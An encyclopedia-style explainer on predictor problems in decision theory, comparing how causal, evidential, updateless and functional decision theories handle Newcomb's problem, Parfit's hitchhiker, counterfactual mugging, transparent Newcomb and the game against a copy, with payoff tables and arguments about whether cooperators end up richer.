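# Updateless decision theory and cooperation with accurate but imperfect predictors

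## What is a predictor problem, and why do the standard theories disagree about it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. In most of the problems it covers, the agent acts and the world then responds. In a predictor problem, a predictor forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses, or before anyone has seen the choice. The predictor may be a psychologist, a computer program, a driver who is good at spotting lies, or another player who thinks much as the agent does. It rewards agents whom it expects to take a certain action, usually one that requires a small sacrifice. Taking that action is called cooperating.

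Two standard theories of rational choice agree in most ordinary situations but can disagree about predictor problems. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected effects, while under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Under a newer rival, updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Part of UDT's appeal comes from a case that CDT and EDT both seem to handle badly.

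### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known predictor problem in 1960, and it entered philosophy when Robert Nozick (1969) published *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the usual version, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nothing it does now can change what is in the boxes.

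| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick made his predictor highly reliable but not infallible. It has made no known mistakes about the agent, who believes that its forecast will "almost certainly" be right. Later, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor an accuracy of 99 percent, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses 95 percent. When Nozick restated the problem in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), he also closed a loophole by specifying that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to let a random event decide.

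### Two ways to compute expected utility

CDT and EDT both start from expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, measured in dollars in these examples. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who decides not to study because she reasons that the effort would be wasted whether she is going to pass or fail. She overlooks that studying would raise her chance of passing. The probabilities in the average therefore have to depend on the action. CDT and EDT differ on what kind of dependence counts, and so on what "likelier" means.

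For EDT it is dependence in the sense of evidence. The agent supposes that it takes action *a*, asks how likely each state of the world *s* is on that supposition, and computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*a*, *s*),

where P(*s* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of *s* given *a*, U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* when *s* is the case, and the sum runs over all the states. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of this view.

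Evidence can run where causes do not. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads next time, though one toss has no influence on another. Causal decision theorists think a choice should ignore links of this sort, and they replace the conditional probability with the probability that *s* would hold if the agent were to do *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) · U(*a*, *s*).

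The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate P(*s* | do(*a*)), the agent takes its causal model of the situation, sets its own action to *a*, cuts the links between that action and its usual causes, and changes only what the action affects. If the action has no influence on *s*, P(*s* | do(*a*)) equals P(*s*) for every action. Robert Stalnaker, Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and others formulated CDT differently, but all these versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

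Take a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, one-boxing makes it 99 percent likely that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing makes it 1 percent likely:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favors one-boxing by a wide margin, and it would still do so with a much weaker predictor.

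Under CDT the agent has some probability *p* that the box is full, and since the choice cannot affect the contents, *p* is the same in both lines:

- one-boxing: $1,000,000 × *p*
- two-boxing: $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is. The accuracy of the predictor has dropped out of the comparison altogether.

### Dominance against expected value

The CDT argument for taking both boxes also has a simpler version that needs no probabilities. One action dominates another if it does better in every possible state. In the table above, taking both boxes (the bottom row) dominates taking one, because the agent gets $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. The opposing argument is that one-boxers will nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

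Both arguments persuade many people. Nozick reported in Gardner's column that of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 favored one box and 37 favored two. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and a few proposed to cheat. Nozick also explained that two-boxers expect to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000, but still think taking both boxes is the better choice. They are often misread as trying to outwit the predictor.

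One way to resist dominance is to say that it applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the actions. The student's reasoning failed because they weren't, and "the box is full" is not independent of one-boxing either. We can also redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither action dominates.

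Nozick considered this way out in his original paper and rejected it because of examples like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S, but not T, carried a gene that kills its bearers painfully in their thirties and also gives them a scholarly temperament. The man has to choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer the academic life whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing it would be evidence that S was his father, so he becomes a baseball player to make an early death less likely. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's career has no effect on who his father is. Dominance still seems the right guide here, even though the probabilities are linked to the action. Nozick concluded that such a link is not enough to set dominance aside, and that the action has to influence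 the state.

David Lewis made the same complaint in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he wrote that the noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In another version of the complaint, a friend who wishes the agent well can see inside the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will want the agent to take both boxes. An agent who knows in advance what this better-informed friend would advise seems unjustified in doing anything else.

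The inheritance case proves less about Newcomb's problem than it first appears to. Defenders of EDT have a general reply to such cases, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out for a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, someone who feels that desire already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds none. EDT would then give the sensible answer. Yudkowsky and Soares make a different point, that a predictor works from an accurate model of the agent's reasoning and a disease does not. Nozick himself warned that nobody can settle a hard case merely by producing a similar easy one, because whatever makes the first case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

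### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the game against a copy

Newcomb's problem can look too contrived to matter. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most familiar example in game theory, does not have that drawback. Two players choose separately, once, and without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

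| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates because a defector gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, whereas they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent. Both are deterministic, so they always choose the same action in the same situation, and both know that they are identical. Neither one's action causally affects the other's, so the CDT agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy also defects, and each gets 1. The EDT agent reasons that the copy will certainly make the same choice it does, so it cooperates for a payoff of 2 rather than defecting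 for a payoff of 1.

The disagreement is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and many decision theorists accept that defecting against one's own copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein think it is clearly a mistake. The CDT calculation holds the copy's action fixed while varying the agent's, so it gives weight to outcomes in which the two act differently, which cannot happen. A causal decision theorist can agree that such outcomes will not occur and still hold that the agent would have done better by defecting, given what the copy did.

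That the copy game resembles Newcomb's problem is no accident. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they are a single problem in different dress. He changed the payoffs so that each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves it. Two prisoners who both decline get a million each, two who both take the money get a thousand each, and one who takes it while the other declines gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. (The smaller payoffs above come apart in the same way: defecting is taking 1 for oneself, and cooperating is handing 2 to the other player.)

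Each prisoner is offered a thousand and may also receive a million, but nothing he does affects whether the million arrives. It arrives if the other prisoner declines the thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem it arrives if the predictor forecasts that the agent will decline. Lewis removed this difference by first pointing out that the forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no influence on it. He added that nobody needs to form a belief about what the agent will do, provided that the million depends on some process that *could* serve as a basis for prediction. The most obvious such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

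Another person is usually a poor replica of you, but Lewis argued that evidential and causal reasoning conflict even when the replica predicts your choice only slightly better than chance. If he is right, fallible predictors are the normal case and Nozick's near-perfect being is an exception. Lewis called Prisoner's Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", but he would have defected in them however alike he and his partner were, just as he took both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

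### Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT has been the theory that cooperates in the cases so far, but it loses that advantage in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver around is a stranger. He offers her a large reward for a lift home, but he can pay only once they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him there for the night.

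Deciding in the desert that he will pay does not help him because, as Parfit observed, a person cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. Someone who never acts against his own interest knows that he will not pay once he arrives.

Yudkowsky and Soares's version has higher stakes and a fallible driver. The agent is dying in the desert, and being left there is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver offers a ride to town in exchange for $1,000 from a cash machine there. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The driver is the predictor in this problem, and the agent cooperates by paying her.

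Suppose that the agent has reached the town. A CDT agent refuses to pay, because the rescue has already happened and paying would only cause the loss of $1,000. An EDT agent refuses as well. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favors one-boxing because the choice is evidence about the forecast, and so about the contents of the box, which the agent does not yet know. In town, the agent can already see that it is safe, so paying would give it no further evidence of the rescue and would leave it $1,000 poorer.

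An agent that can foresee this refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will nearly always notice. If she is 99 percent accurate about honest and dishonest passengers alike, an agent that would pay on arrival can expect to lose about $11,000, most of it from the 1 percent chance that she wrongly leaves it behind. An agent that would refuse can expect to lose $990,000. Agents that follow CDT or EDT can make this calculation while they are still in the desert, and they would bind themselves to pay if they could. If they can't, they choose again on arrival, already knowing they have been rescued, and the calculation no longer affects their choice. It still affects a UDT agent's choice, because that agent continues to judge its policy from the standpoint it had before the driver stopped.

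## How does updateless decision theory choose?

Updateless decision theory began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been arguing about predictor problems for some time. Dai set out to combine ideas from those arguments into a single procedure, and asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S. It also receives an input string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output, Y, which is its decision.

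### Choosing what a program returns

A CDT agent compares actions by what they cause. Dai compared outputs by what follows if S, given the input X, returns Y. Most immediately, every program that calls S with input X gets Y back. Dai also counted programs that never call S but call a different routine that always gives the same answers. A routine can also be linked to S more loosely, for example by agreeing with it on only some inputs or by returning only the first bit of its answer.

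A predictor that works out what the agent will do is running S, or something that gives the same answers, outside the agent. So when the agent considers returning "one box", it must suppose that the predictor's calculation also returned "one box". This requires the agent to believe only that two calculations of the same thing have the same result, not that its choice affects the past.

Dai treated the physical world as a program too, one that contains S as a subroutine. The agent doesn't know which program its world is, so it considers a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each candidate would produce an execution history, a complete record of what happens when it runs, and the agent's utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories. If the agent's preferences about one candidate don't depend on what happens in the others, the function reduces to a probability for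 each program and a utility for each history. Those probabilities serve as a prior, though Dai treated them as part of the agent's preferences. Dai suggested that by default the list should cover every mathematical structure, since we cannot rule out that all of them exist.

When an input X arrives, the agent takes each output Y that it could return and works out how likely every combination of histories would be if S returned Y on X. It then averages the utilities and returns the output with the highest average. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the average as

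EU(*Y*, given input *X*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where *E* is a combination of histories, one for each program, and M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run in just that way if the agent answered *X* with *Y*.

Dai's agent uses X only to find out which calls to S it is answering. It then counts the effects of its answer in every program on the list, without conditioning on having received X. A Bayesian agent would instead discard the candidate worlds in which it observes something else and rescale the probabilities of the rest. According to the LessWrong entry on updateless decision theory, an EDT agent conditions on its action and its observations, while the original version of UDT conditions only on its action.

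Dai included an example to show that choosing without updating usually doesn't throw information away. An urn holds five red and five white balls. As someone draws them one by one, the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far. A Bayesian would say 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Dai's agent gives the same answers without updating. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in drawing orders that begin with a red ball. The other orders add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect the comparison. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is also red in 4 out of 9.

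The same reasoning applies whenever the agent's response to an observation matters only in worlds where the agent makes that observation. The two methods can recommend different actions if the response also matters in other worlds, for instance because a predictor in another possible world rewards the agent for what it would do in this one.

### Counterfactual mugging

Earlier in 2009, Vladimir Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging*, had described a case of exactly this kind. Omega, a predictor whom the agent knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. (These are the sides of the coin as Dai used them. Nesov had them the other way round.)

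Nesov ruled out the obvious reasons for paying. The agent heard about the game only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand. It will never meet Omega again, and paying will change nothing else in the world. Nor can it still receive the $10,000, which Omega would have given it only if the coin had landed the other way.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, for the same reasons that they refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. According to the entry, a CDT agent would commit itself to paying if it got the chance before Omega scanned it, because the commitment would then cause a favorable forecast, but it would refuse after the scan, even before learning how the coin landed. An EDT agent would still agree at that point, provided it thinks its choice is good evidence of what Omega's simulation did.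 The entry adds that both might pay even after seeing heads if they took seriously the possibility that they were themselves the simulation.

Dai wrote the game as a short program that the agent evaluates once for heads and once for tails. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give $100". On tails, it calls a separate routine, Omega_Predict, instead of S. This routine predicts S's answer to "heads", and the program adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows:

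| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S answers "heads" by paying | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| S answers "heads" by refusing | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that receives the input "heads" finds that its answer affects the outcome in both columns, directly in one and through the forecast in the other. It weights the columns equally, as it would have done before the toss, and pays. The advantage of paying is half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, the same figure Nesov reached by asking what the deal was worth in advance.

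The table assumes that Omega_Predict never makes a mistake, but UDT allowed for imperfect predictors from the beginning. In Dai's original post, the agent has to look inside the routine and "try to figure out how accurate it is". The agent pays if answering "give $100" makes the matching forecast sufficiently more likely. Dai left that estimate to a "mathematical intuition" module but did not specify how it works. The module stands in for a solution to the open problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out, such as what a particular program will return. Some later versions of UDT replace the module with a search for proofs.

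The answer also depends on the prior, as a comment under Nesov's post illustrates. The commenter imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega and nothing to agents that would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Using Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better once *p* is above about 33 percent. An agent that has just met Omega knows that it has not met No-mega, so an ordinary Bayesian would set *p* to zero. A UDT agent keeps the *p* it started with. It pays if that *p* was below the threshold and refuses if it was above, even though Omega makes the same request in both cases.

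### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai found a flaw in this procedure in 2010. Suppose Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

The copy with the number 1 considers what would follow if its procedure answered "1" with A. The procedure might then also answer "2" with A. By symmetry, answering "1" with B would go along with answering "2" with B, so both options look worthless. Alternatively, answering "1" with A might go along with answering "2" with B. Then, again by symmetry, both options appear to earn $10. In either case the agent has no reason to prefer one option over the other, so it might as well take A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they both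 get nothing.

Each copy chooses one output at a time, but it needs a plan for both numbers. Dai's fix, called UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside and compare complete policies, of which there are four here.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies compare the policies without using their numbers, so they break the tie by the same rule and choose the same policy. Each copy then looks up its own number and takes the action the policy assigns to that number.

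In McAllister's notation, a policy is a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*)

for every policy it might be following, where M(*f*, *E*) is now the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent followed *f* throughout. It finds the best policy, *f*\*, and answers any input *X* with *f*\*(*X*). The input plays no part in the calculation, so the agent needs to do it only once. A comment under Dai's original post had already described something close to this. An agent's creator with unlimited time could write out a giant table with the best response to every possible input, and the agent should return whatever that table would say.

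The flaw also appears in cases where the copies must choose alike. In an example from the LessWrong entry, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing, however, if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that follows the original procedure may take the $10 if it expects its counterpart to do the same, since a mismatch would leave it with nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies and always takes the $20.

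*UDT1.01* (2024), the first post in a series on making the theory computable, explains the failure using game theory. We can think of the agent in each situation it might face as a separate player, with all the players wanting the same thing. They can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached together. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own move. An agent that chooses a policy can avoid this problem because it sets all the players' moves at once.

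This takes an enormous amount of computation, because a policy has to cover every sequence of observations the agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are 1,023 different sequences of fewer than ten observations, and so 2^1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. UDT 1.1 is therefore better understood as a standard for the best choice than as a method anyone could run. It also applies to fewer cases than the example might suggest, because Dai's repair relies on copies that share the same code and preferences.

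### Transparent Newcomb

The transparent Newcomb problem clearly shows the difference between policies and actions without involving copies or coins. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box *after seeing it full*. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006).

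Suppose the agent sees the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent does too, because it can already see what the box holds. But a perfect predictor would have predicted this and left the box empty, so neither agent ever sees the million. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies instead.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
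|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty | $0 |

The box contains the million only under the two policies that leave the $1,000 behind when the box is full. An agent that has chosen one of these policies takes only the full box when it sees the million, because it follows its policy instead of choosing again. With a perfect predictor, the policies in the top two rows tie, but the first does better if there is any chance that the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, where the rescue corresponds to the million and payment in town corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind.

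The words "upon seeing it full" are essential. If the predictor simply filled the second box whenever it expected the agent to take one box, an agent could follow the policy in the bottom row, taking both boxes if the second is full and only one if it is empty. Every forecast about this agent would be wrong, so no accurate predictor could exist. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that even the purely statistical claim that the predictor is right in 99 percent of one-boxing cases and 99 percent of two-boxing cases cannot be true of such an agent, so the problem does not depend on causation. Some philosophers have responded by forbidding agents to adopt this policy. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let the forecast depend on the agent's policy rather than its action. A forecast of how the agent would respond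 to a particular observation is then a forecast about part of its policy, which removes the circularity.

### Two separate ingredients

UDT differs from CDT in two ways that are easy to confuse. A UDT agent chooses using its prior, without updating on its observations. It also takes into account every place where something computes its decision, including places its body cannot influence. A theory could adopt either feature without the other.

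MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs to distinguish them. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, such as the decision, the forecast and the payoff, with arrows for the influences between them. A mechanised graph adds a second node for the rule that determines each variable. The rule behind the decision is the agent's policy, and the rule behind the forecast depends on that policy, because a good predictor's forecasts track it. A CDT agent imagines setting the decision node, which cuts the decision off from the policy and leaves the forecast unchanged. An updateless agent imagines setting the policy node, which changes the decision and the forecast together. It also has to stop conditioning on what it has observed, because an agent that chose a policy but still assumed the box was full would take the $1,000.

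Decision theories also differ in what setting the policy node changes when there is a copy of the agent. On a physical reading, the agent imagines its code running differently on its own machine while the copy carries on as before. On a logical reading, it imagines the code giving a different answer wherever it runs. On an evidential approach, the agent sets nothing and conditions on its decision or policy. Each of the three approaches can be used with or without updating, which makes six theories.

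| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Game against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, only updating matters. The three theories that update take both boxes, and the three updateless theories take only one. In the game against a copy, updating makes no difference because there is nothing to observe, and the two causal theories defect while the others cooperate. Updateless CDT gets the million in both versions of Newcomb's problem with no appeal to logic, because its policy was in place before the predictor studied it, but it still defects against its own copy. *The Entangled Dimensions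 of Decision Theory* also separates what an agent supposes about its act from how it handles information, and includes a third dimension for how it scores gambles, but warns that a position on one dimension can restrict the positions open on another.

Timeless decision theory, UDT's closest relative, clearly has the logical ingredient. Its inventor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had discussed it on LessWrong but had not yet published the details, and Dai wrote his post partly to fill that gap. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) later set out the theory, which adds nodes for abstract computations to a causal graph. The agent regards its decision as the output of one of these computations and picks the output that leads to the best result across all instances of that computation, such as the agent itself and the predictor's simulation of it. The simulation need not be exact, as long as it gives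 the same output as the agent. If the agent is unsure whether it does, an extra node can represent that uncertainty, and the agent still takes one box if it thinks a match is likely enough. It is less clear whether a timeless agent chooses before updating. The LessWrong Wiki calls its answer to a single counterfactual mugging apparently undefined, though Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game repeats.

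Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, has both ingredients. An FDT agent that observes *x* imagines setting its own decision procedure's output for input *x*, and lets everything that depends on that output change with it. The observation determines which output the agent sets but does not change the agent's probabilities. In transparent Newcomb, the procedure's answers to a full box and to an empty box are separate nodes, and an agent that sees the million sets the first. Like Dai's original procedure, FDT chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, but that the difference appears only in certain problems with several agents.

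UDT and FDT still differ in how the agent works out what would follow from an output it may not give. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph of logical dependence and cut links in it, as a CDT agent does with a causal graph. According to a comment by Soares in the LessWrong entry, Dai does not endorse this and hopes instead for a way of conditioning on the output, as EDT does, under uncertainty about logic. That would seem to put UDT in the row for updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless group it with FDT, because the two seem to aim at the same notion of dependence and because UDT apparently gives a different answer from updateless EDT in the problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition, so the comparison can't be exact. The difference hardly matters for problems with a predictor, since UDT, FDT and updateless EDT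 give the same answers in the table, and all three need some way to tell how far a forecast depends on the agent's choice.

The idea of choosing a policy and sticking to it is older than any of these theories. David Gauthier defended a version of it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argued that causal decision theorists should take one box, and MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between his proposal and FDT with updating. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham examined cases where standard decision theory leads agents to disaster only because they cannot bind themselves in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that such cases should not count against a theory. Meacham argued that this defense has surprising implications for other debates about rational choice, and suggested rejecting it.

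## Why adopt a procedure that cooperates with an accurate predictor?

An agent that pays the driver after the rescue, or leaves $1,000 behind in a transparent box, gives up money it could keep. The three main arguments for doing so are that cooperators end up richer, that an agent that would have bound itself to cooperate should act as if it had, and that even a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate if it saw the problem coming. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein are the main source for all three. They often argue for FDT, but the arguments support UDT just as well.

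### Cooperators end up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on results. Everyone, they argue, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. It would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one that her parents had reason to hide from her. The argument has this form:

1. Agents that cooperate with an accurate predictor end up richer, on average, than agents that do not.
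2. The best explanation is that the cooperators choose rationally and the others do not.
3. So it is rational to cooperate.

Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, explains why the argument needs the step about explanation. Without it, the argument would have to assume that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Expected return here is expected utility as EDT computes it, so a causal decision theorist would deny that assumption.

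The usual objection is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Wells illustrates this with a problem called Bluecomb, in which the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue, a blue-eyed agent, plays every month and takes only the opaque box, while green-eyed Green takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000, and Green nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 each month for no reason, and Green could not have done any better, because Green never had the opportunity that made Blue rich.

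Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain and fills the box if it finds a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers then get rich because people with that property usually find a full box. Wells still thinks wealth can be evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. If a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, then on average people who take the box for free gain $1,000 and people who insist on paying $3,000 for it lose $2,000, a difference that can only come from their choices.

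Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could design a problem to reward any theory, however bad. For example, a predictor might pay only agents that always pick the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. Agents can choose how many boxes to take, unlike their eye color.

A causal decision theorist will answer that taking one box today does not put the neural property in yesterday's brain. Whether the comparison with blue eyes is good therefore depends on what the scan detects. It is good if the scan finds a mark that one-boxers merely happen to carry, but if the scan predicts what the agent will conclude by reasoning, the comparison leaves out the prediction's dependence on that reasoning.

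*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a way to express this difference in numbers. Suppose a decision theory makes the agent take both boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor then forecasts two-boxing with probability *q*(*p*). Write *x* for the sum in the transparent box and *z* for the prize in the opaque one. The agent's average payoff is

*x* · *p* + *z* · (1 − *q*(*p*)).

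As *p* rises, the agent gains at the rate *x* and loses at the rate *z* times the slope of *q*. If that slope is always below *x*/*z*, the agent earns most by adopting CDT and taking both boxes. If it is always above *x*/*z*, the agent earns most by adopting a theory that recommends taking one. With the usual amounts, *x*/*z* is 0.001. In Bluecomb the slope is zero, because adopting a different theory would not change anyone's eyes, so an agent would do best to adopt a theory that recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem the slope can be close to 1. The success argument therefore has a basis for treating the two problems differently, as long as the question is which theory to adopt before the forecast. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still say that the best theory to adopt is not the best guide to what to do afterwards.

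### Success as an argument for EDT

EDT agents also take one box in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's defenders were using the success argument long before FDT existed. Several philosophers have since used the same argument against EDT. Their cases help to show whether cooperating for evidential reasons differs from cooperating as a matter of policy.

Wells adds a predictor and a light to the box that holds either the check or the invoice. After the coin toss has determined what the box contains, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the check and it expects the agent to take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and it expects the agent to buy. Otherwise it tosses a coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose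 without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If the agent buys the box, the predictor must have expected this, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the check, so buying guarantees a profit of $3,000. Taking the box for free carries a one in three chance of the invoice and gains about $2,667 on average, so the agent buys. If the light is off, buying loses about $3,667 on average and not buying loses $4,000 for certain, so it buys again. The agent foresees that it would buy either way, so it pays the $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average it loses $1,000, while a CDT agent with the same chance of a check looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

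A UDT agent also gains $1,000. No policy it could adopt affects the coin that filled the box, and buying costs $3,000 under every policy, so it never buys.

Arif Ahmed objected that the EDT and CDT agents are not in the same situation when they decide whether to look, because they expect different things of themselves later. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which the agents don't differ in this way. A player sees the result of a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A Demon, who has accurately forecast the player's strategy but has not seen the coin, then tries to guess how it landed. If the coin lands heads, Up is better whatever the Demon does, so the player only has to decide what to announce on tails.

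| Strategy | Average payoff on heads | Average payoff on tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up on both | 220 | 34 | 127 |
| Up on heads, Down on tails | 40 | 44 | 42 |

An EDT agent that sees tails compares 44 with 34 and announces Down. This reveals how the coin landed, so the Demon always guesses correctly. Under Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, the agent announces Up every time, so the Demon has to guess blindly. The agent then wins 400 whenever the coin lands heads and the Demon guesses tails.

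Weatherson does not take this as evidence for Gallow's theory. The EDT agent would come out ahead if the prize were below 60 instead of 400, although the two theories disagree only about tails and the prize is available only on heads. The size of the prize determines which agent is richer but plays no part in the reasoning that divides the theories. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently rely on success arguments, but leaves open whether defenders of a theory like FDT can. A UDT agent does take the prize into account when it compares the rows of the table, choosing the first row when the prize is 400 and the second when it is below 60. The success argument therefore fits UDT better than it fits EDT, although a critic could reply that UDT is bound to do well by a measure it was built to maximize.

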